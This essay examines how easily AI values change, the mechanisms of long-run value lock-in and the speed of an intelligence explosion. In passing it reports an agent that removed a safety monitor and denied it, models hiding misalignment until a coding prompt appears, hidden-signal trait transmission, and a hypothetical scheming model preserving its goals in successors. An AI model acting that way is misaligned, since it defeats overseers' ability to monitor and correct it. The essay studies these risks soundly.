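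*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's character and gives it a crucial role in training. In January 2026 it replaced a much shorter list of principles from 2023. It covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it, so even a single developer can give different characters to different systems.

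OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In October 2026, the company reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). An earlier version had a section on being approachable that made a warm, empathetic style the default (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). The new version drops most of the style rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

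Some of the deletions were substantive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections, though traces of both remain. He thinks this was a mistake. OpenAI also now lets users override a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions, which previously only the company could change.

But Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. It keeps the same absolute prohibitions and the same basic order of whose instructions take priority. OpenAI can evidently revise its models' values whenever it likes, but has so far chosen to keep most of them.

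The document is also easier to revise than the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Small changes in training with broad effects

Training sometimes changes a model's behavior far more than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave already trained models a little further training (fine-tuning) on examples of insecure code. The models then began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

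Later work has found emergent misalignment in many models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code, and other copies on secure code for comparison. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another AI scored the answers. In all four families, the scores fell after training on insecure code.

The change can be just as easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Weakening or strengthening these patterns could make the model behave better or worse. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to good conduct, also reversed the misalignment.

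By Ammann's standard, this looks more like a change of values than anything in the persuasion experiments does, because the model's behavior changes across many unrelated situations. The change took little effort, whether or not a model holds values as a person does.

Precise changes are much harder. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that the misbehaviour is broad but stronger on some questions than on others. A repair can also seem to work when it has not fully worked. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed insecure code with harmless training data. The resulting models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt suggested a coding task, and did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code.

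Misalignment can spread even through data that looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and researchers deleted any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. Developers can therefore change a model's values without meaning to or seeing anything wrong in the data.

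### MacAskill's case for AI character

MacAskill thinks the character of AI systems is among the most important and neglected influences on how the transition will go. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he compared designing it to choosing the personality of the world's workforce, including the advisers of heads of state. He expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI. Many won't have strong views about those decisions and will be happy to let the AI guide them. Character could also matter a great deal in rare situations, such as when someone asks an AI to help seize power or to design the next generation of AI.

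He adds that today's choices may set precedents for superintelligence, in which case writing an AI's constitution is "like writing instructions to god".

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against an agenda of making them better people. He said they might accept this from an AI that shared their values, but not from one whose makers held very different philosophical views. MacAskill replied that he wants AI to have broad prosocial drives, such as nudging people towards choices they would approve of on reflection, rather than to promote a particular moral view.

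This only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to decide which drives are broad enough to be acceptable. The leading developers already take different approaches. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

Another weakness of the precedent argument is that values this easy to revise may have no lasting effect. If OpenAI can remove its section on loving humanity in one update, a later team can remove whatever today's team writes. A well-designed character could still prevent a disaster in the next few years without affecting superintelligence. MacAskill expects most of the impact to come in the near term, through effects on problems such as the concentration of power.

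### Plastic compared with what

Of the three, only the values of AI systems are clearly unusually plastic today. Older means of passing on values, such as schools, churches and constitutions, don't let a few people write down a character, train it into a system that talks to millions, and replace it a year or two later.

To judge whether AI makes people's values easier to change, the natural comparison is with human persuaders. Months after a conversation, AI's advantage over them was 1.5 points, measured on opinions about policy rather than values. It is harder to judge whether institutions have become easier to change, because nobody has a good measure of how much effort it took to change them in the past.

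How easily AI values change would matter much more if people came to rely on AI for their moral judgements, or gave it enough power that its own values decided what happened. Neither is generally true yet, so someone could accept everything above about AI systems and still doubt that human values are any more plastic than they were in 1950.

It is less clear how the present compares with the future than with the past. AI values are easy to change largely because developers can retrain a model whenever they like, and that may be just as true in a hundred years. If so, the present is unusual only compared with the past, and someone who wants to shape AI values has no special reason to hurry.

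## What could make the values of that period last

If developers can still retrain their AI systems at will in a hundred years, the values they give those systems during the transition need not last, and the second premise of the argument fails. History also gives reason to doubt the premise. Conquerors, prophets and lawgivers have tried for thousands of years to determine how later generations would live, and those generations have undone or reworked most of what they did. The case for the premise is that advanced AI could remove the causes of change that made those earlier attempts fail.

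### The objection that effects fade

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, calls the objection persistence scepticism. Persistence sceptics accept that extinction has permanent effects, but they think everything else, even a world war or a global dictatorship, eventually stops mattering.

In a thought experiment from the paper, terrorists with engineered germs have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would prevent this, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as the harm lasts. If the harm is permanent, the world government is worse than the risk, because a 99% chance of the full value is better than a certainty of 95% of it. But if civilisation lasts a billion years and the harm fades after ten thousand, the loss is about one part in two million of the total value, and the world government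 is much better than the risk.

MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it looks. In his Forethought essay, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived us. He also sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. If we treat both chances as even and independent, only a quarter of human extinctions would leave the region empty. Anyone who thinks preventing extinction matters much more than this fraction suggests must believe our civilisation would be better than its replacements. Sceptics say nobody can make that kind of judgement about how good different civilisations will be over the very long run.

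MacAskill responds to the historical record by arguing that a process can be wildly unpredictable for a while and then stop, like a ball on a roulette wheel. The comparison shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so MacAskill also needs a cause that would make history settle. He proposes technologies that give people more control over what comes after them, together with an end to the shocks that have upset earlier plans.

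### What counts as lock-in

People use "lock-in" to mean several things. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post about the risks, applies it to any feature of the world, typically a bad one, that becomes stable for centuries or longer. *What is lock-in* collects other definitions, including one from 2021 by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in if a single AGI-based agency makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values don't change. Riedel's definition excludes a world of several powers, each of which has fixed its own values.

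Riedel later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, and their definition is the one MacAskill considers best. Lock-in of a feature happens at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After it, there is much less uncertainty, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

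They define global value lock-in in the same way. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, these actors all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

This definition doesn't require anything to stay fixed. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want. Either country's system of government might change dramatically later, but which country dominates could still alter what we should expect of the far future. The definition doesn't specify whose uncertainty counts. A better forecast can reduce uncertainty without anything happening in the world, so the definition makes most sense for an imagined observer who already knows everything there is to know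 at the time.

MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas he worries most about rulers who could change society at any time but never want to. He prefers "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened had history gone differently, if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime (assuming that lifetime is long), and if it changes how good we expect even the very distant future to be.

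The third condition rules out lasting effects that matter little. If everyone in the galaxy drove on the left for a billion years because of a decision made in 2040, the first two conditions would hold, but hardly anyone would care.

### Institutions that AI enforces

The most detailed mechanism is one MacAskill takes from *AGI and Lock-in*. In his version, a government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, the government could build all its police and military robots to obey the constitution, stop anyone from making disloyal ones, and consult the AGI whenever the text is unclear.

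The government also stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The AGIs doing the everyday work will change as they learn, so the government reloads the original and has it check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it, as Americans do today.

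Using AI instead of people to interpret and enforce rules would remove one of the main reasons institutions have changed in the past. New people have always had to interpret and enforce the old rules, and they brought their own opinions with them. Soldiers and officials could also refuse to carry out orders.

Storing the original for a very long time is probably the easiest part. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* cites notes by Riedel on digital error correction, which uses spare copies to undo any change. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a given year, and the keepers compare all the copies annually and restore any that differ from the majority. A single copy would probably fail within a thousand years. With eleven copies, the chance of losing the original in a billion years is less than one in a million. This estimate assumes that the copies fail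 independently, so it would not hold if a ruler ordered the keepers to replace every copy.

Giving the AGI the right goal in the first place is much harder. If training leaves it with a slightly different goal from the one its makers intended, the copies will preserve the mistake perfectly, which might lock in values that nobody chose. Present methods are not nearly reliable enough for a constitution that has to last for ever, since developers' models don't yet fully follow the documents that describe their character.

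Checking the successors may be just as hard. A computer can confirm in moments that two files are identical, but an AGI that has learnt anything is no longer identical to the original. The original would have to judge it by its behaviour or by examining its weights. Behaviour can mislead, as it did when models trained partly on insecure code passed standard tests. MacAskill assumes, at least when discussing AI-enforced treaties between countries, that people will eventually be able to read an AGI's goals from its weights. Such treaties would allow lock-in without a single dominant power, but each side would need to verify that the other's robots obeyed the treaty.

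The scheme also works only if nobody, including the government itself, can later retrain the enforcing AGI.

### Rulers and heirs who keep the same values

Death has always limited how long a dictator can rule. MacAskill asks us to imagine that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate him very closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would also keep rulers alive, though it wouldn't let them copy themselves.

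The technical assumption is that people can copy a mind accurately or stop it from ageing. Even then, a person who lives for ever need not keep the same values. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that individuals change their values within an ordinary lifetime. He adds that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values greatly, and that software is also immortal but "consistently rots".

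The point about individuals is the strongest of these. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them, and members who never died would end that source of change. Old software usually stops working properly because the systems around it change while the program stays the same. An AGI would face a similar difficulty applying an old constitution to a world its makers never imagined, but that doesn't show that the AGI's own goals would drift.

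The third condition requires predicting whether immortality would make the future better or worse, which is also hard. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series that contains his essay, suggests that immortals might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than mortals. MacAskill replies, at least for dictators, that people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic, and that nobody can force a dictator to listen to opposing arguments. So he expects a permanent dictatorship to be bad on average, even though some dictators might turn out well.

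Values could also last if each generation designed the next. Children have never reliably inherited their parents' values, which has been a great source of change. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and thinks parents will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator would then not need to spy on citizens, because they would sincerely support the regime. This again assumes that designers can produce the preferences they want and know that they have succeeded.

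Values could last without a dictator to enforce them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of moral progress. If so, well-meaning parents could stop moral progress by making sure that their children shared their moral views.

Finally, people might modify themselves in ways that make their values last. Today, someone who wants to change their own beliefs can do little more than find new friends or read different things. With a precise enough understanding of brains or digital minds, a religious zealot could make themselves unable to lose faith. Someone who adopted both a desire to obey a teacher and a desire to keep that desire would not want to undo either change. MacAskill worries that social pressure might also lead ordinary people to lock in their views, for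 example by making their disgust at an unpopular opinion permanent.

This mechanism needs the most precise technology, because it has to fix one belief in place without damaging the rest of the mind. It matters in the very long run only if the people who use it keep power or pass on their fixed values.

### Fewer shocks from outside

Even rulers who never die and never change their minds can lose power when the world changes. New inventions have often overturned old hierarchies, but the number of possible inventions may be limited. MacAskill uses the term "technological maturity" for the stage at which society has discovered essentially everything it could. No new weapon or industry would then upset the existing order. Advanced technology would also let governments predict floods and epidemics and avoid many of their own mistakes.

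Society wouldn't have to discover everything, since change would slow as fewer inventions remained. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* mentions a quicker route, in which the people in power ban new technology. But a world without new inventions could still have new ideas. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire without the help of any major technological change, and a society at technological maturity could have its own prophets and reformers unless one of the other mechanisms prevented it.

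Conquest is another source of change that might disappear. Attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches, but MacAskill thinks that star systems might be easy to defend permanently. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and find their targets from light-years away. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers hoped to gain. If so, whoever first received a star system could keep it.

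The initial division would therefore matter a great deal. If whoever arrives first keeps the territory, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will get most of the galaxy, while an auction would favour the richest. This assumes that defence will be easier than attack at a level of technology nobody has seen, which is highly speculative. Even if defence is easy, a settlement that nobody can invade might still change its values, either through a revolution or gradually.

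### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, and then use the 20 years to secure 40. If this continues, a short period of control becomes permanent. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Control can also deepen over time, for example if a group first secures its own position and only later locks in particular laws.

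Whether the process goes on indefinitely depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. If each term is twice as long as the last and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every term, they need 27 terms to last a billion years and have about a 6% chance of getting there. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each term, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. In that case, most of the risk comes in the first few terms, before the leaders have the technology to replace unreliable soldiers and successors.

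MacAskill gives several reasons why leaders would keep trying to make their values last. Whatever they value, power helps them promote it, and they may think it reckless to let a rival ideology take over later. Fear of new weapons would give them a reason to build surveillance systems, which also help suppress opponents. If they could live indefinitely, self-interest alone would be reason enough to try.

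But leaders can change their aims. MacAskill (2025) restated the idea in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, and Jacob Watts commented that it seems to hold the rulers' motives constant. The Soviet Communist Party kept renewing its power for about seventy years, then lost it after its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, set out to reform the system. A struggle among the leaders, a foreign rival or a long delay in AI development could also interrupt the process.

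The same post describes a hopeful version. The country that leads in AI might pause development for a month to think, then decide it needs longer. Or delegates from every country might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year, and then negotiate again. MacAskill hopes such steps could lead to "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best outcome. Watts thought it less clear why one pause would lead to a longer one, because the purpose of a pause is to let people change their minds. He also noticed that a series of ever longer constitutions could become a gradual lock-in.

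If escape velocity is possible, people can influence the long run well before the technology for lock-in exists. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have done this, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their liberal ideals. Their influence would have been largely luck, since nobody in 1787 could have foreseen this. Such early influence would also make the transition a little less special, because some of the values that became permanent then would have prevailed because of people who lived centuries earlier.

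### Competition

Karnofsky calls his original discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident about it. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to see what their citizens are doing. The main exception is competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad by enemies that also have advanced technology.

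He sees three ways this might end. One power might get so far ahead that it had no rivals left, the great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone, or space settlements might be easy to defend. He doesn't claim any of these will happen.

Hanson thinks MacAskill mixes up two routes to stable values. In one, an undying power takes over the world and imposes its values. To Hanson, only Bostrom's sudden intelligence explosion seems remotely capable of producing such a power, and he doubts it will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values wouldn't last forever. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it offers little comfort, because a billion years is about as long as Earth should stay habitable.

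In Hanson's other route, nobody takes over, and competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. This is a more serious challenge to the second premise, because the surviving values might last as long as civilisation does and still be the same whatever people did during the transition. Karnofsky describes a similar future, in which the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings end up populating most of the galaxy. Such an outcome would last, but it wouldn't meet MacAskill's first condition, because it could not easily have gone another way. People in the transition could then have lasting influence over values only by limiting the competition.

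Karnofsky also thinks that even if lock-in is impossible, this could still be the most important century for humanity, because it would be our last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He is right that such a change would deserve far more attention than it gets. But without lasting effects, it would matter mainly to people living in the following centuries, and the longtermist argument for spending resources on it would be much weaker.

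### A society that keeps revising itself

People might also prevent lock-in deliberately. MacAskill, as quoted by Schliesser, writes that open-minded values are the better kind to lock in if lock-in is unavoidable, but that removing the risk altogether is "even better". Karnofsky calls the result true dynamism, a future that stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have set up protections. He argues that if the alternatives were permanent control and ruthless competition, establishing such a society might be the most important thing anyone ever did.

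That seems right only if the dynamism lasts. Karnofsky himself observes that the longer a society stays open, the more chances it has to choose lock-in, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. If an open society had a 1% chance per century of falling to such a government, it would have about a 63% chance of falling within 10,000 years. To stay open for a billion years, it would need protections almost as reliable as those a dictator would want.

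In a society that keeps revising itself, a particular moral rule adopted during the transition would survive only if later people kept agreeing with it. Rules for making revisions, such as who can propose a change and whether the losers of an argument may raise it again, could matter for much longer. MacAskill's focus on values covers such rules, since he includes values that specify how they should change.

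Continual revision might also lead everyone to the same values. Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that early actions may have lasting effects if society has several possible long-term equilibria, because those actions may change which one it reaches. If good arguments eventually led every open society to one set of values, a society's starting values would matter little, as long as it stayed open. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that all futures would converge in this way. A dictator might learn what is truly valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change. These reasons are strongest when one person has power, and weaker when societies really want to revise their views.

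### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, and each is equally likely today. If events this century removed a third of the variance, then by 2100 the chance of a wonderful future would be roughly 79% if things had gone well and 21% if they had gone badly. That would be a large change in humanity's prospects, but much would still be undecided.

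He presents the number as his own view and gives no model for it. In August 2025, he cited Metaculus forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, and he thought it more likely than not that advanced AI would bring explosive progress. But to calculate the reduction in variance, one would also need to know how likely people are to use AI for lock-in, how long the results would last and how much better some would be than others, and he has arguments but no data on these questions.

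He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover, which makes the figure more relevant to values. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the related claim that lock-in this century is "reasonably likely" and at least as likely as extinction. The second part is a weak claim, because someone who gives extinction a 2% chance could accept it and still think that lock-in almost certainly won't happen.

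A large fall in the variance of possible futures would make this century pivotal, but people alive now would not necessarily have much influence over the outcome. A coin toss between two permanent world governments would also cause such a fall, even though no one could control the result.

If MacAskill is right, this century will remove a third of the variance, and two-thirds will remain in 2100. How later centuries compare depends on when the rest disappears. If it disappears evenly over the following ten centuries, each will account for less than 7% of the original total, and this century will stand out. If a third of whatever remains disappears each century, the next one will account for 22%, and people then may have nearly as much influence as we do. A fund that grew one percentage point a year faster than the economy would have 2.7 times its present share after a century, which could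 more than make up the difference in influence.

A single later event, such as the division of the galaxy, might also settle most of what is left. MacAskill thinks people could be ready to launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He calculates that sending them at close to the speed of light would probably take no more than the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours.

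## How the speed of AI progress changes the leverage

MacAskill estimates that this century will remove a third of the variance, but the estimate doesn't specify how quickly. With ninety years to make the decisions involved, people could try something, see how it worked and try again, whereas with two years the decisions would fall to whoever happened to be running governments and AI companies. This is the argument from fast takeoff, a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A faster takeoff means more hard-to-reverse choices each year and fewer people making them.

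### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI companies' computing power for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and better software has cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year. If AI ever does as much research as all human researchers combined, and the trends continue, total research effort will start to grow hundreds of times faster than before.

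A rough calculation shows how much room for error this leaves. If human research effort grows 4% a year, a century of it equals about 1,240 years of work at the starting rate. If AI research effort started equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would do that much work in about two and a half years. If efficiency stopped improving and only the hardware grew, it would take just under eight years.

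However, the calculation treats every year of research as equally useful. A thousand researchers may duplicate one another's work, and they can't finish a ten-year drug trial in a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's job.

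To show what a century of progress in a decade might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 as if they had all happened in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

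Faster technological progress causes trouble because some things don't speed up with it, including human thought, conversation and the timetables of parliaments. If people had sped up tenfold too, history would have gone the same way, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

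The founding of institutions may be the part of this imaginary decade that matters most for values. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months. If MacAskill is right that institutions are easiest to shape when they are new, the people who drafted their rules would have had extraordinary leverage. They would also have had little experience to learn from. NATO's founders had watched the United Nations at work for more than three years, but in the imaginary decade they would have had only about four months.

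### What haste does to influence

President Kennedy's advisers argued for days before he settled on a blockade of Cuba. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

A 31-hour crisis would have been just as pivotal as the real one, because it could have led to the same war. But the decision-makers would have had less time to find out which option was better, so they could have expected to do less good and would have had less influence in MacAskill's sense. So speed can make a period more pivotal while reducing how much good people can expect to do with each decision in it.

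Faster progress can raise or lower total influence, depending on how badly haste affects judgement. Suppose a minister with time to think picks the better of two options 75% of the time, 25 percentage points better than chance. A tenfold speed-up gives her ten decisions in the time she used to have for one. If haste cuts her success rate to 55%, she is only 5 points better than chance on each decision, but over ten decisions she still does twice as much good as before. If it cuts the rate to 52%, she does less good than before.

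Haste has a different effect on people who plan ahead. MacAskill's earlier remark that unpredictable technology makes long-range plans unreliable applies to them. A foundation that spent the early 1920s drafting rules for future weapons would probably have written about poison gas and bombers, because physicists hadn't yet discovered fission. In the compressed history, those rules would have been out of date by the end of 1926.

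### Ord's doubts about an explosion

The fastest scenarios require an intelligence explosion, and Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause one. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he contrasts today's self-improvement with Yudkowsky's older picture of a single program that rewrites its own code. Today, thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems that take over coding and simple experiments first. But progress may be limited by other work, such as choosing which experiments to run, noticing the important conceptual problems and inventing new designs. Ord said that current systems hadn't shown these abilities. Even if AI could do all of this work, progress might level off as the problems became more complex.

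About two months later, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, added a mathematical argument against the most extreme kind of explosion. Models of self-improvement often use the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it reaches infinity on a definite date. Hardly anyone expects capability to literally become infinite, but it would be alarming if progress followed such a curve even for a while.

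Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build each system before it can help build the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a week, there can be only 52 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite, however large the improvements. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. He suggests that growth might speed up while the rounds get shorter, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

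Even with a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than any exponential if each improvement makes the next one disproportionately larger. Ord also warns that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, it would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

### The case that an explosion is possible

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the best current case for the other side. It defines an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, so its argument doesn't require capability to become infinite.

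Their central question is whether AI would add research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. They measure this with the "returns to research effort". Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

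They also cite evidence against Ord's doubts about judgement. In some situations, AI systems already predict which research ideas will work better than human experts do. Models have also improved most at tasks where a computer can check the result, and much of AI research consists of such tasks.

But Chan and colleagues admit that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the evidence suggests that better software alone won't cause an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which is Ord's generation time. With four generations a year, each would have to bring two and a half years of progress to compress a decade of progress into one year. Developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training.

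It will be hard to tell from early data who is right. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth towards infinity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of how far companies have automated AI research. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes further acceleration more likely, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. But the pace METR found was twice the earlier one, which is far less than a tenfold increase.

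### Why a temporary speed-up would be dangerous

Ord thinks self-improvement would make AI riskier in four ways even if the acceleration soon ended. The first is that AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety or new laws, so people would be less prepared for systems of any given ability. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to make and deliver each dose of a vaccine.

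Second, a misaligned model could corrupt its successors. In Ord's example, a scheming GPT-8 designs GPT-9 and preserves its own objectives in the new model. This is the danger most relevant to lasting values. Developers can change an AI's values today because they control the training, but a model that did most of the work on its replacement could preserve its goals through every later retraining, a kind of lock-in that nobody had chosen.

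Third, society could lose its early warnings. People learned to regulate cars and guns partly from the harm that weaker versions did. If five years of AI progress happened in one year, people might never see the intermediate systems whose failures would have prompted them to act. Finally, the first company to speed up could gain a lead that its rivals couldn't close.

Chan and colleagues mention reasons things might go better. AI could also accelerate safety research, or it could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give people time to respond. But AI helps with safety only if people can trust its work, and Chan and colleagues see using AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem.

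### One rule in three transitions

A hypothetical example shows how speed affects the value of acting early. Suppose that before the transition starts, a country writes a rule for what its government's AI systems should do when an official gives them an illegal order. The rule has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, such as a loophole for the army. The legislature takes two years to notice a problem and vote on an amendment, and each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the flaw. The rule becomes permanent when the transition ends.

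A group of reformers can work either before the transition, which halves the chance that the original rule is flawed, or during it, which raises the legislature's chance of success at each attempt from 20% to 30%. The numbers are illustrative, and making the rule permanent assumes that lock-in happens.

| Length of the transition | Attempts to amend | Chance that the flaw becomes permanent | If reformers work before | If reformers work during |
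|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year (explosion) | 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Ten years (fast progress) | 5 | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Forty years (steady progress) | 20 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

In an explosion, the legislature can't correct anything, so the reformers can help only by working beforehand. If the transition takes ten years, working before it and working during it are about equally good. If it takes forty years, working during it is better, but the reformers make very little difference because the legislature would almost certainly have fixed the rule anyway.

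If the reformers can foresee the flaw, they achieve most by preparing for an explosion, where they cut the risk by 25 percentage points. If they have only a one in ten chance of predicting how the government will use AI, their early work cuts the risk by 2.5 points in an explosion and by less than 1 point in the ten-year transition. In the ten-year case, they would do much better to wait and work during the transition, which cuts the risk by 8 points. The unpredictability of technology, which worries MacAskill, can therefore outweigh the advantage of acting early.

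The effect of speed on people's leverage also depends on where they work. A company that trains a new model every three months could change how the AI handles illegal orders four times during the one-year explosion, while the legislature couldn't act at all. If each attempt had the same 20% chance of fixing the problem, the chance of a permanent flaw would fall from 50% to about 20%. Someone who could influence those training runs would still have a good deal of leverage after everyone else had lost theirs.

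The example may make slow transitions look safer than they are, because it assumes that every amendment improves the rule. A legislature with twenty chances to amend a rule could use some of them to open loopholes rather than close them. The extra time helps only if most amendments are improvements, which depends on who is trying to change the rule and what they want.

### Attempts to lengthen the window

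In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their models safer. Amodei added that the delay would give the public more time to debate how society should use the technology. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, though he still considers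 a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

One form of speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but committed Anthropic to only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). He said the company might lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

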